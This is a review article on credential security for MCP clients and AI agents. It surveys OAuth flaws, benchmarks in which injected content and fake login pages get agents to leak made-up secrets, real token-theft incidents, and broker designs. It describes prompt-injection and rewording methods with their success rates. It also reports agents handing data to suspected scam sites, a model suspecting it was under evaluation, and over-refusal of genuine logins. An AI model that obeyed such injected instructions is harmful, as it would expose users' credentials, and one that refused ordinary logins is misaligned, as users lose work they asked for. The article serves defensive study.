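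The most direct test of an MCP client is in *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, by Felix Billières, a penetration tester who publishes as Elliot Belt. In early 2026, Belt examined the login code in MCP's Python SDK, which developers can use to build clients. The code accepted a metadata document that combined a legitimate provider's login page with an attacker's token endpoint. The user would log in on the genuine page, and the client would then send the authorization code, the PKCE verifier and its own client credentials to the attacker.

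Lodderstedt and colleagues had warned of this combination in RFC 9700. Belt attributes it to three missing checks. The code did not check that the issuer in the metadata matched the address used to find the document, or that the endpoints were on the same host as the issuer. It also accepted any authorization server the tool server named, without checking whether the two were related.

These checks differ in usefulness. The first stops an attacker from claiming an honest server's issuer identifier, but Belt's hostile server gave its own identifier and would have passed. The second would catch the mixed document, but it would also reject any honest provider that keeps its endpoints on different hosts. It would also miss the original mix-up attack, in which the attacker declares only their own endpoints and then forwards the browser. The third is hard to define because a tool server may legitimately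 use another company's authorization server.

Belt also recommends making the issuer check on the authorization response mandatory. This is the strongest of the proposals, but it works only if the honest provider sends `iss`.

Anthropic, the company that introduced MCP, closed the report as a duplicate of a public request to make that check mandatory. According to Belt, Anthropic agreed that the analysis was accurate, but no patch existed when the article appeared. MCP's July 2026 revision requires the missing issuer checks, but the Python kit and the applications built on it may not perform them.

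The demonstration is also narrower than the tests of integration platforms. Belt ran the kit's own parsing functions against a hostile server and recorded the credentials the server received, but did not attack a finished product or redeem a code at a real provider. A real provider would issue a code only for a client identifier and redirect URI that it recognised. The result is good evidence that widely available code lacks a defence, but weaker evidence that any particular agent is vulnerable.

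### How many MCP servers use OAuth

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey, and it covers servers. The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for devices and services on the internet, then contacted 28,715 candidate addresses and kept the 7,973 that answered as MCP servers. They checked 100 of these by hand and found that one had been misidentified.

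About 41% of the servers required no login or key, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used a static token or API key. So almost half of the servers that required a credential relied on fixed secrets, which issuer checks cannot protect. Most of the unauthenticated servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, which makes the 41% figure less alarming, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

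The survey leaves out servers that run on a user's own machine, and it probably undercounts those behind company firewalls or content delivery networks. It also counts each server once, regardless of how many users it has.

Zhou and colleagues then tested OAuth servers for nine kinds of flaw. They began with the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration and removed duplicates, broken servers and those open only to a company's own staff. This left 119, about 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey. Every one had at least one flaw, and together they had 325.

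That headline result depends heavily on the definition of a flaw. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, was that anyone could register a client with any redirect URI. This is dangerous, and several of the study's nine vulnerability listings concern it. But open registration is also how unfamiliar MCP clients get connected, and an attacker still has to get a user to complete a login for the hostile client.

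At 81 of the 119 servers, the researchers could omit or weaken PKCE during login, so a thief might be able to redeem a stolen code without the verifier. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such downgrades succeeded against 43% of general OAuth providers that supported PKCE. Some weaknesses may come from shared code. Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare*, an article sponsored by the access-management company Teleport, reports no tests of its own but points to a published PKCE bypass in a library called workers-oauth-provider.

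Zhou and colleagues assumed that the MCP server and its authorization server were honest, so they did not test whether clients resist a mix-up. They worked with their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

None of these studies measured how often criminals use the flaws. The researchers looked for weaknesses in products, not for traces of past attacks in the vendors' logs, and a victim who saw only a genuine login page would have little to report. The tests do show that the same mistake recurs in products from unrelated teams, years after it was first described publicly. A developer who builds a client for many servers should expect to make it too, unless someone tests for it.

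### Support for the individual defences

The figures below come from Zhou and colleagues, who published theirs in May 2026, and from an undated Obsidian Security article that appeared after the November 2025 revision of MCP.

| Feature | Sample | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | 7,973 live remote MCP servers | 2,428 (30.45%) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Static token or API key | Same servers | 2,312 (29.00%) | Zhou and colleagues |
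| No authentication | Same servers | 3,233 (40.55%) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Automatic client registration | 2,428 MCP servers with OAuth | 1,118 (46%) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Automatic client registration | 660 authorization server endpoints | 27 (4%) | Obsidian Security |
| Registration through a document the client publishes | 78 MCP authorization servers | 3 (under 4%) | Obsidian Security |
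| `iss` in authorization responses | None | No count | None |
| Resource indicators | None | No count | None |
| DPoP | None | No count | None |

The two figures for automatic registration differ because they come from different kinds of servers. Existing authorization servers rarely support it, as Obsidian's sample of 660 endpoints illustrates, whereas many MCP servers run an authorization server built for the purpose. MCP had made published client documents its preferred method of registration, yet the figure for them was three in 78, which shows how slowly a new rule can spread.

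None of these studies gives adoption figures for the three defences that matter most against impostor endpoints. Luo and colleagues describe adoption of the `iss` parameter as low but give no figure. Zhou and colleagues published their survey two months before MCP adopted the issuer check, so even a count from their data would now be out of date. Probably almost no MCP servers use DPoP, because the current specification calls for clients to send ordinary bearer tokens.

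The missing figure for resource indicators is the most serious gap. Since June 2025, MCP has required clients to send them and tool servers to check the audience of each token. Nobody can judge how much protection this gives without knowing how many authorization servers honour the indicators and how many tool servers reject tokens issued for another server. The nine flaws that Zhou and colleagues tested for did not include failure to check the audience.

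Counting the authorization servers that support `iss` and DPoP should be fairly easy, because servers can list both in the metadata that Zhou and colleagues already collected. Testing audience checks takes more work, because the tester has to log in, obtain a genuine token for one server and see whether a different server accepts it.

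## Experiments in which injected content asks an agent for credentials

Issuer and audience checks run in ordinary code, so a tester can verify them by reading the code or sending it a bad response. Whether injected content gets an agent to disclose a credential depends on how the model responds to that content, which can vary from run to run. Researchers therefore give an agent made-up secrets, show it hostile content many times and count how often it leaks a secret.

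The 2026 results seem to conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic report that planted instructions now rarely succeed against their latest models. But when users asked recent models from both companies to log in through a link, the models gave account details to unsafe login pages in 20% to 50% of trials.

### Fake login pages

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a simulated web with 15 fictional services. In one setting, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to log in; 256 of the links lead to unsafe pages and 256 to genuine ones. In the other, the user only asks the agent to sort an inbox, where one email among unrelated messages links to a login page. That page is unsafe in 128 cases and genuine in 128. The inbox setting more closely matches induced disclosure because the request to log in comes from the attacker's email. The researchers fixed the attacks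 in advance and did not adapt them to a model's defences.

The study counted a leak when the server's log showed that any value from the agent's store of account information had reached an unsafe page. The store held passwords along with identity, financial and medical details, and the study gives no separate rate for passwords. Most leaks probably included a password, since the login form came first.

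| Model | Leaks when asked to log in | Same setting, wrong address only | Leaks while sorting an inbox | Genuine inbox logins not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | about 12% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | about 25% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | about 29% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | about 38% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | about 43% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
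| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | about 64% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | about 75% | about 41% | about 45% |

The "wrong address only" column averages six of the eight kinds of unsafe page. The other two kinds had the right address but an unencrypted connection or a certificate warning, which exposes a password to someone on the network rather than to an impostor endpoint. The unencrypted page fooled nearly every model. Opus 4.8 leaked the password on 90.6% of unencrypted pages when asked to log in, but on only 9.4% of pages with a misspelled address.

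Leaks were rarer in the inbox setting, but the agents also did not complete many of the genuine logins. Ahmed and colleagues count these cases as false refusals, which is debatable because a user who asks an agent to sort an inbox may not want it to log in anywhere.

Newer models did better in *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and tested six models on them: Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Flash versions of Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1. On the 44 sites where the main sign of fraud was a phishing form, the models completed the harmful step in 4% to 10% of cases. These forms asked for logins, card data or one-time codes, so this rate isn't specific to credentials either. When the user's own instructions contained a password, code or recovery phrase, no agent submitted it.

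The design of the fake pages probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Wu and colleagues made every site show a sign of fraud before the final step, whereas most fake pages in the test by Ahmed and colleagues differed from the genuine ones only in their address. The operator of an impostor such as calendar-sync.example has no reason to show a warning sign, so the higher rates may better indicate how likely such an impostor is to succeed.

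Planted text can also make a login seem necessary for a task that doesn't need one. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cloned 80 real web pages, added a pop-up to each and ran 1,175 ordinary tasks on them. They counted an attack as successful if the agent entered made-up sensitive information into the attacker's login form, again without separating passwords from other data. The average success rate across GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 was 86%. In a smaller test that allowed up to nine attempts per page, the attack succeeded on every page against every model.

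The attack text in that study was partly adaptive. An automated process revised it until it worked on two stand-in models, one of which had a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions, but the process did not use feedback from the agents under test. All four models are now well behind the current ones, so the 86% is better evidence about the method than about today's products.

Agents can leak sensitive data even without planted instructions. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports tests of twelve models on plain attacker-owned sites with no injected commands or hidden text. Some agents gave these sites sensitive data even when explicitly told not to share it.

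### Secrets sent through a tool call

An agent can also leak a secret without visiting a login page, by putting it in an outgoing request. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a dummy session token and a policy that allowed sending it to only one trusted host. The user then asked the agent to summarize a web page written by an attacker. They counted a leak if the token appeared in a request to another host or in the reply to the user. A matching run with a clean page confirmed that the attacker's text caused each leak.

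GPT-4o resisted all 200 attacks with plain wording. Of 160 attempts that reworded the same request to look like part of the task, 40% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the exact wording. For one type of attack, an attacker who tried three different wordings had about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the agent in this experiment took only one step. On the ChatGPT product, none of 48 valid trials produced a leak. Rahman and Kim could not see inside the product, so they do not attribute the result to the model or to the software around it.

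More recent coding models have recognised at least one direct attempt at theft. In *Bad Memory* (2026), researchers planted an instruction to steal an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, in files that a coding agent keeps as its memory. GPT-5.2 removed the instruction in every trial, in one example replacing it with a security rule, and GPT-5.5 removed it in 80% of trials. However, GPT-5.2 missed a different planted instruction, to use a tool without authorisation, and copied it into another of the agent's instruction files.

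### Credentials and other private data

Some benchmarks that seem to measure credential theft also cover the theft of other personal data. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) has a category called "Credential Phishing", but in several of its example tasks the agent copies a social security number or bank details from a file into a fake form. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a mixture of personal data and a password and sent them to 91 scam sites.

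Other studies concern privacy and involve no impostor. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents use more personal data than a legitimate task needs. *AgentTell* (2026) covers 9,760 sessions in which an agent could reveal a secret through its choice of actions on a website. That kind of leak matters for a secret such as a medical condition but hardly for a token, because an attacker needs the whole token.

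A combined leak rate is also hard to apply to tokens because the right destination for a token is usually clearer than for an address. A user may want an agent to give their address to a shop it has never visited, so the agent has to judge each case. But a calendar token normally goes to one known server, and sending it elsewhere is almost always a mistake.

### Developers' own injection tests

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that plants malicious instructions in content an agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with the new model, so attacks succeeded about one eighteenth as often. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so part of the gain may be resistance to this particular attacker.

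Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved more on prompt injection than on any other agent safety test in its system card. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

These figures cover injected instructions in general, not credential theft specifically, and they depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat describes February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 in which all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

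Fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks from 2024, helped establish the practice of planting instructions in the data that tools return. Since then, OpenAI has retired two of its injection tests because recent models score too well for the results to be useful. Newer tests let the attacker search for an attack that works. Anthropic, for example, tests its browser extension against an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to be effective.

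A model that resists prompt injection may still fall for a fake login page. Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 only 5.5% of the time in 15 attempts, but the same model gave account details to 31.2% of the unsafe pages when a user asked it to log in. In that setting, the page contains no command that conflicts with the user's request, and often only the address is wrong. Training a model to ignore outsiders' instructions may therefore do little to make it check addresses.

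### Warnings, security instructions and training

Ahmed and colleagues compared four levels of help for agents that a user had asked to log in. The table gives the share of unsafe pages that received account information.

| Model | No guidance | General safety advice | Real domain and an instruction to compare | Address-checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 23.4% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
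| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 53.6% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 59.4% | 25.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 70.3% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 75.5% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 85.9% | 54.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 88.5% | 71.9% | 62.5% |

General advice to act safely made little difference, while giving the agent the real domain helped a lot. For the two Claude models, the remaining leaks match a gap in the instruction. One in eight unsafe pages (12.5%) had the correct domain but no encryption, which comparing domains cannot catch. These models may therefore have rejected nearly every page at a wrong address.

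The comparison also reduced false refusals for five of the seven models. GPT-5-mini failed to complete 25% of genuine logins without guidance and 1.6% with it. The model may have been refusing because it was unsure. The services were fictional, so a model that wasn't given the real domain could not know which suffix a bank's true address had. An agent that has just discovered an unfamiliar tool server has the same problem.

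Telling the agent to be careful had a larger drawback. When users asked GPT-5-mini to check the link first, leaks fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but the share of genuine logins it didn't complete rose from zero to 46.9%.

Wu and colleagues found a much better trade-off with a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams. For three of the models, the warning lowered the completion rate by 24 percentage points on scam tasks and by only 3 on legitimate tasks. On payment tasks, the scam completion rate fell from 34% to 2%. They don't report a separate effect for credentials, where the rate was already low.

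The warning may work because it reminds the model to use an ability it already has. When Wu and colleagues asked agents directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, but during ordinary tasks they stopped and reported a problem in only 75% of cases. In 45% of successful scams, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Roy and colleagues also describe agents that suspected a site but still gave it data.

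Longer instructions also seem to help, though the evidence comes from 1Password, which sells a password manager. The company tested agents on office tasks such as reading email and filling in login forms, and their safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%. After the company gave the models a 1,200-word security document, critical failures fell from 65 to 2. These failures include stolen money and compromised systems as well as leaked passwords. 1Password wrote both the test and the document, so the improvement could be smaller on attacks that the document does not anticipate.

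Rahman and Kim show that the effect of such instructions can depend heavily on their wording. Their original confidentiality policy had almost no effect on GPT-4o: reworded attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time with it and 38.1% without it. A broader policy against disclosing the token in any form reduced the success rate to zero, but the rate rose to 48.8% when they replaced the general ban with a list of specific forbidden behaviours.

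The evidence on training is also mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic report large gains for their latest models, and much of the improvement probably comes from training. But when Rahman and Kim applied SecAlign, a published method for training models to resist injection, to an agent with tools, 32.5% of their attacks still got through.

### Repeated attempts and realistic tests

A low success rate may offer little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

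1 − (1 − p)^k

At OpenAI's earlier rate of 3.77%, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with about 330 at 0.21%. That is an improvement, but 330 attempts might still cost very little if each one is an email.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give a 98% chance of at least one success after 20 attempts, but the measured rate for Opus 4.6 was only 78.6% after 200. Presumably, almost no attack works in some situations. However, an attacker may not care whose token they get. If 100,000 agents read the same hostile page and 0.21% of them obeyed it, there would be 210 victims.

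Even if none of n independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit is about 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios with Opus 5 and about 6% for the 48 ChatGPT trials. Neither limit applies to attacks the testers did not think of.

Models may detect that the secrets in these tests are fake. Ahmed and colleagues gave every made-up credential an explicit prefix and used web addresses reserved for examples and testing. A model that recognises a test might be more careful than usual, or less careful because nothing is at stake. In 70% of its runs on the scam sites, Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated that it was being evaluated. Excluding runs with such remarks changed no model's overall rate by more than eight percentage points. Telling three models that their payments were real also made almost no difference, but nobody has published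 the same comparison for credentials.

The tests also leave out most of OAuth. Ahmed, Guo, Rahman and their colleagues used passwords, personal details or dummy strings, without an authorization server to issue tokens or a resource server to reject them. Their results therefore apply most directly to agents whose model can read a password or API key. They provide little evidence about MCP clients that attach tokens in code, where the model cannot see them, and they cannot show how often audience restriction or proof of possession would make a leaked token useless.

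Wu and colleagues come closest to testing OAuth, with eight scam sites whose consent screens request more access than the task requires. An agent that approves such a request gives the attacker access without handling a token. Wu and colleagues calculated rates only for the four sites where the excessive request was the main sign of fraud. The six models' rates on those sites ranged from 0% to 60%, but four sites are too few to estimate how often agents would approve such a request.

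## Case reports of credentials reaching the wrong server

In the experiments, agents leaked made-up secrets to researchers. Five well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve working products. In three of them, attackers stole tokens from companies that connect AI products to their customers' accounts. In the other two, researchers demonstrated flaws in agent software, and no theft is known. The credential was a bearer token or an API key in all five cases, and none involved a mix-up during login.

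Judgments about defences are inferences from the published accounts, not findings of the investigators, unless attributed to a named source.

### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a code-hosting service, from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded code and looked for further secrets, then got into the Amazon cloud environment that ran Drift and took the customers' tokens.

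The attacker used the stolen credentials to export data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. In Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded that the attacker mainly wanted to collect more credentials. They saw the attacker search the exported data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

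Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker used a single credential for a chat tool to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, then spent several days studying it. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted 104 Cloudflare API tokens into those cases. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and found no sign of misuse.

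On 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned three days later that it was a victim. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google then revoked those tokens.

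Salesloft later changed the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated every affected OAuth token. It could not invalidate API keys this way, so customers who had connected Drift through API keys had to revoke each one themselves at the service that issued it.

The attacker also tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, which sells login and identity software. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. This is unusually good evidence for a defence, because the same attacker succeeded elsewhere with the same kind of token. Other customers could probably have done the same, since Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses.

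Okta also argues that DPoP prevents this kind of replay. Okta sells DPoP support, but the argument is sound if the private key is somewhere the attacker can't reach. In this case, the attacker was inside the environment that held the tokens, and Mandiant found that they had also taken secrets from environment variables. They would probably have taken a signing key stored the same way. With a non-exportable key, the attacker would have had to get signatures from Drift's own systems, which is slower and gives defenders more activity to notice.

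Shorter credential lifetimes would have helped less, because a thief who also has usable refresh tokens can get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its Salesforce integrations every week, but the attacker's first login and final export were only five days apart.

### Vercel and Context.ai

The breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, began with an employee's use of Context.ai, an outside AI tool that held OAuth tokens for its users' Google Workspace accounts. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to a Lumma Stealer infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. Lumma Stealer is malware that collects saved passwords and similar secrets. Context.ai confirmed in an advisory, quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), that an intruder had entered its Amazon cloud environment in March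 and had probably taken some OAuth tokens too.

The attacker took over the Vercel employee's Google account and used it to reach some of Vercel's internal environments. According to Vercel's bulletin, reproduced in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*, the attacker could read environment variables "that were not marked as sensitive". Developers often keep API keys in such variables, so this theft, like the one at Drift, could supply credentials for further thefts.

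Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, no more than about seven weeks after the tokens were taken. It brought in Mandiant and law enforcement and published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application so other companies could check whether their staff had approved it. The investigation later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, along with some customer accounts that seemed unrelated to Context.ai, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*.

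An issuer check would not have helped, because the employee had connected the tool to the real Google. Audience restriction would not have helped either, because the attacker used the access at Google, where it was valid. Proof of possession might have worked, under the same condition as at Drift. The company that lost the most had not suffered the original theft. It had no control over how Context.ai stored its tokens, but it could control which outside applications its employees connected to work accounts and how much access each application got.

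### Composio's stored connections

Composio manages tokens for other companies' agents. On 21 May 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had got into an internal AI tool that monitored its infrastructure. From there the attacker gained further access until they could run their own code in the environment where Composio carries out agents' tool calls. Composio (2026) has not said whether prompt injection played a part.

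The attacker obtained credentials for 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and one or a few connections at each of about two dozen other services. Together, these made up about 0.3% of Composio's active connections. The attacker probably also had access to a cache containing 5,241 of the API keys that customers use to call Composio itself. The company advised customers to check GitHub for activity in a roughly eight-hour period on the morning of 21 May.

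A few of these tokens gave much more access than the rest. One GitHub token belonged to Composio and gave access to its production code. Gmail tokens belonging to some employees let the attacker into other internal systems, because those systems log people in by emailing them a link. Audience restriction alone does not prevent this, because a token valid only at a mail server can still open accounts elsewhere if other services treat access to a mailbox as proof of identity.

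Cleaning up took days. Composio revoked tokens at about 100 services and deleted every customer API key created before the night of 22 May, which stopped customers' products from working until they created new ones. Some credentials were beyond its reach:

- Most of the API keys that users had given it for outside services had no revocation mechanism that Composio could call, so users had to replace them at each service.
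- Google refuses to revoke some tokens on request, for example where a company's administrator approved the application for everyone. Composio put all the connections it could not revoke at under 5%.
- Deleting a connection in Composio did not necessarily invalidate the token at the other end.

Composio asked more than 50 providers to find and revoke exposed credentials on their side. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* describes the incident from the perspective of a customer whose own systems had not been breached. Late on the night of the disclosure, Hyperagent learned that the stolen credentials included GitHub tokens belonging to some of its users.

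Composio also limited existing API keys to the network addresses that each customer had used in the previous two weeks. Valid keys then stopped working for some customers, typically because they were using a VPN or their address had changed. The address restriction that protected Okta is therefore much easier to apply to a chat service with fixed servers than to an agent on a laptop.

Newer thefts may follow the same pattern. In *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, Arghire (2026) reported in November that attackers had been harvesting AI access tokens, partly for "LLM-jacking", or running language models at someone else's expense. The counts below exclude these disclosures because they are only a month old and first accounts of a breach often change, as Google's account of Drift did within two days.

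### A project file that redirected an API key

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads some of its settings from a file in the project it opens, so that a team can share them. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security firm Check Point reported that this file could change where the program sent requests meant for Anthropic. Someone who could edit a project, or persuade people to download one, could redirect the requests to their own server. Every request carried the user's API key, and the program sent several before the user had answered the prompt asking whether to trust the project.

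Someone who steals a key can run up charges on the victim's account. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could also give access to files that a team shared in an Anthropic workspace, including files that colleagues had uploaded with their own keys. The thief could read or delete these files and add others. The access had no expiry time, so it would last until someone revoked the key.

Check Point reported the flaw to Anthropic on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. GCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) gives 2.0.65 as the first safe version. The program now makes no requests until the user has accepted the project, but a user who accepts a hostile project presumably still sends the key to whatever address the project's settings file specifies. The researchers used their own keys and report no victims.

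In this case, ordinary client code attached the key to a routine request and sent it to a counterfeit resource server, without any involvement from the model. An issuer check would not have helped because there was no login. Audience restriction would not have helped either, because the key was already valid at Anthropic.

Proof of possession would have protected the credential but not the other data in the requests, which included file names and recent commit messages (developers' notes on their changes). Earlier in 2025, Check Point had also found that project settings could make Claude Code run commands on the user's machine. Anthropic fixed those flaws separately, but an attacker with that access might have copied a signing key from the disk along with the token.

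### A link that sent out a gateway token

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Users manage it through a web page, which connects to a program called the gateway and stores a token for it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) records that this page accepted an unchecked gateway address from the link that opened it, then automatically connected to that address and sent the stored token. A victim who clicked a hostile link gave the token to the attacker, who could use it at the real gateway to loosen the limits on the agent's tools and run commands on the computer.

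Some users had set the gateway to accept connections only from the same machine. This did not protect them, because the victim's own browser made the outgoing connection.

Researchers at the firm DepthFirst found the flaw, and OpenClaw's developers released a fix in late January 2026. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes demonstrations in which the takeover took only milliseconds after the click, and reports no confirmed widespread exploitation. At that speed, limiting a token's lifetime to an hour or even a minute gives almost no protection. The attack would probably have been stopped by a bound token, or by a much simpler rule allowing the page to send a gateway's token only to the address on file for that gateway.

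### Which defences would have mattered

The table compares the five cases based on each credential as it was at the time. The last column covers limits on the network addresses from which a service accepts a credential. These limits are not part of OAuth's defences.

| Case | Issuer check | Audience restriction | Proof of possession | Short lifetime | Network restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
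| Drift | No | No | Yes, if the key was out of reach | Little | Yes; it worked at Okta |
| Vercel | No | No | Yes, if the key was out of reach | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Composio | No | No | For OAuth tokens, if the key was out of reach | Little | Perhaps |
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes | Somewhat | Perhaps |
| OpenClaw | No | No | Probably | No | No |

Audience restriction does poorly because in all five cases the credential already existed and was valid at the real service. It may still have limited the damage in ways nobody reports, since investigators have less to describe when a breach stops at one service.

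The issuer check would not have changed any of the outcomes, because all five attackers skipped the step it protects. This is not a reason to reject the check, but companies that adopt it should not expect it to prevent theft from a token store.

More surprisingly, none of these cases involved induced disclosure, in which an attacker persuades a model to write a secret into a message. Most of the recent experimental work has focused on this kind of attack. In the three thefts, the attacker took tokens from storage or from the systems around it. In the two flaws, client software attached the credential and sent it to an address that an outsider had supplied. Keeping credentials away from the model would therefore not have prevented these cases. Preventing leaks through the Claude Code and OpenClaw flaws also required controlling where the client sends credentials, including when a settings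 file or a link supplies the address.

Secrets can also leak without an impostor. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (November 2026) reported on a search of public code repositories by the security firm Apiiro. Claude Code keeps a local file so that it doesn't have to ask for the same permission twice, and secrets can end up in that file. Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in copies of the file that developers had published, and another 1,160 in places such as older versions of files and saved chat transcripts. Once a secret's owner has made it public, checking destinations doesn't help, but quick expiry does, as does binding the secret to a key, provided that the key isn't in the repository too.

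### Why these cases are a biased sample

Published incidents overrepresent attacks that are large and leave traces. A theft from a token store affects many customers at once, and some of them have good logs. Cloudflare could reconstruct the export even though the attacker had deleted the job that performed it. If one person's assistant sends a calendar token to a stranger, nobody might investigate. A mix-up leaves what looks like a normal login at the right service. Even a victim who notices that an account has been misused may never learn how the attacker got in.

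The researchers' findings have a different bias because security firms tend to examine popular products and prefer flaws they can demonstrate reliably. A program that sends its key to the wrong address does so every time, whereas a model may leak a secret in one run out of fifty.

Even without these problems, five cases would be too few to show that login confusion or induced disclosure is rare. If a third of all such incidents were mix-ups, a random sample of five would contain none about 13% of the time, since (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13. The cases are good evidence that attackers steal bearer tokens in bulk and use them.

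## Designs that keep credentials and destinations out of the model's control

In the Claude Code and OpenClaw flaws, client code sent a secret wherever a settings file or a link pointed. The fake login pages tricked models into doing much the same. Several designs address both problems by taking the credential, the choice of destination, or both away from the agent. Even a completely deceived model then has no credential to leak or no way to reach the impostor.

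### A broker that adds the token

A credential broker stores an agent's tokens outside the agent's environment and adds them to outgoing requests. For the scheduling assistant, it works like this:

1. The user logs in to calendar.example, and the broker stores the token together with that address.
2. The model asks for tomorrow's events. The agent's request contains no token, only a label such as "calendar".
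3. The broker checks that the request is going to calendar.example and that its rules allow the operation.
4. It adds the `Authorization` header, sends the request and passes the reply back to the agent.

If injected text tells the model to send its calendar token to calendar-sync.example, the model can send only the label. If the model tries to call that address through the broker, the request fails the check in step 3.

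Anthropic recommends this pattern in its deployment guide for Claude Code, but notes that most services use encrypted connections, so a proxy between the agent and the service cannot add a header without decrypting the traffic. The developer can allow this by installing the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment. Alternatively, the agent can call a custom tool that passes the request to a program outside that environment, and that program makes the encrypted connection. In the hosted version of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the agent's git program has only a limited credential. A proxy checks that credential and what the agent is doing, for example that it is pushing code to the configured branch, before attaching the real GitHub token.

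In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built and tested a broker that runs on the user's machine. The agent receives a handle that works only in its own session. Before adding the key to a web request, the broker checks the method, host and path, rejects any authorization header the agent supplies, and compares the request body with a fixed format. The design relies on the broker, its policy and secret store, and the operating system's separation between programs, so an attacker with administrator rights could defeat it.

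The test used scripted prompts designed to make the agent reveal an API key. The key leaked in every run when the agent held it directly and in none when CapSeal held it. All the legitimate requests succeeded, and the broker added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to requests to a local server. The test could not show whether the broker's destination check helps, because no run sent an authenticated request to a forbidden host or path even without CapSeal.

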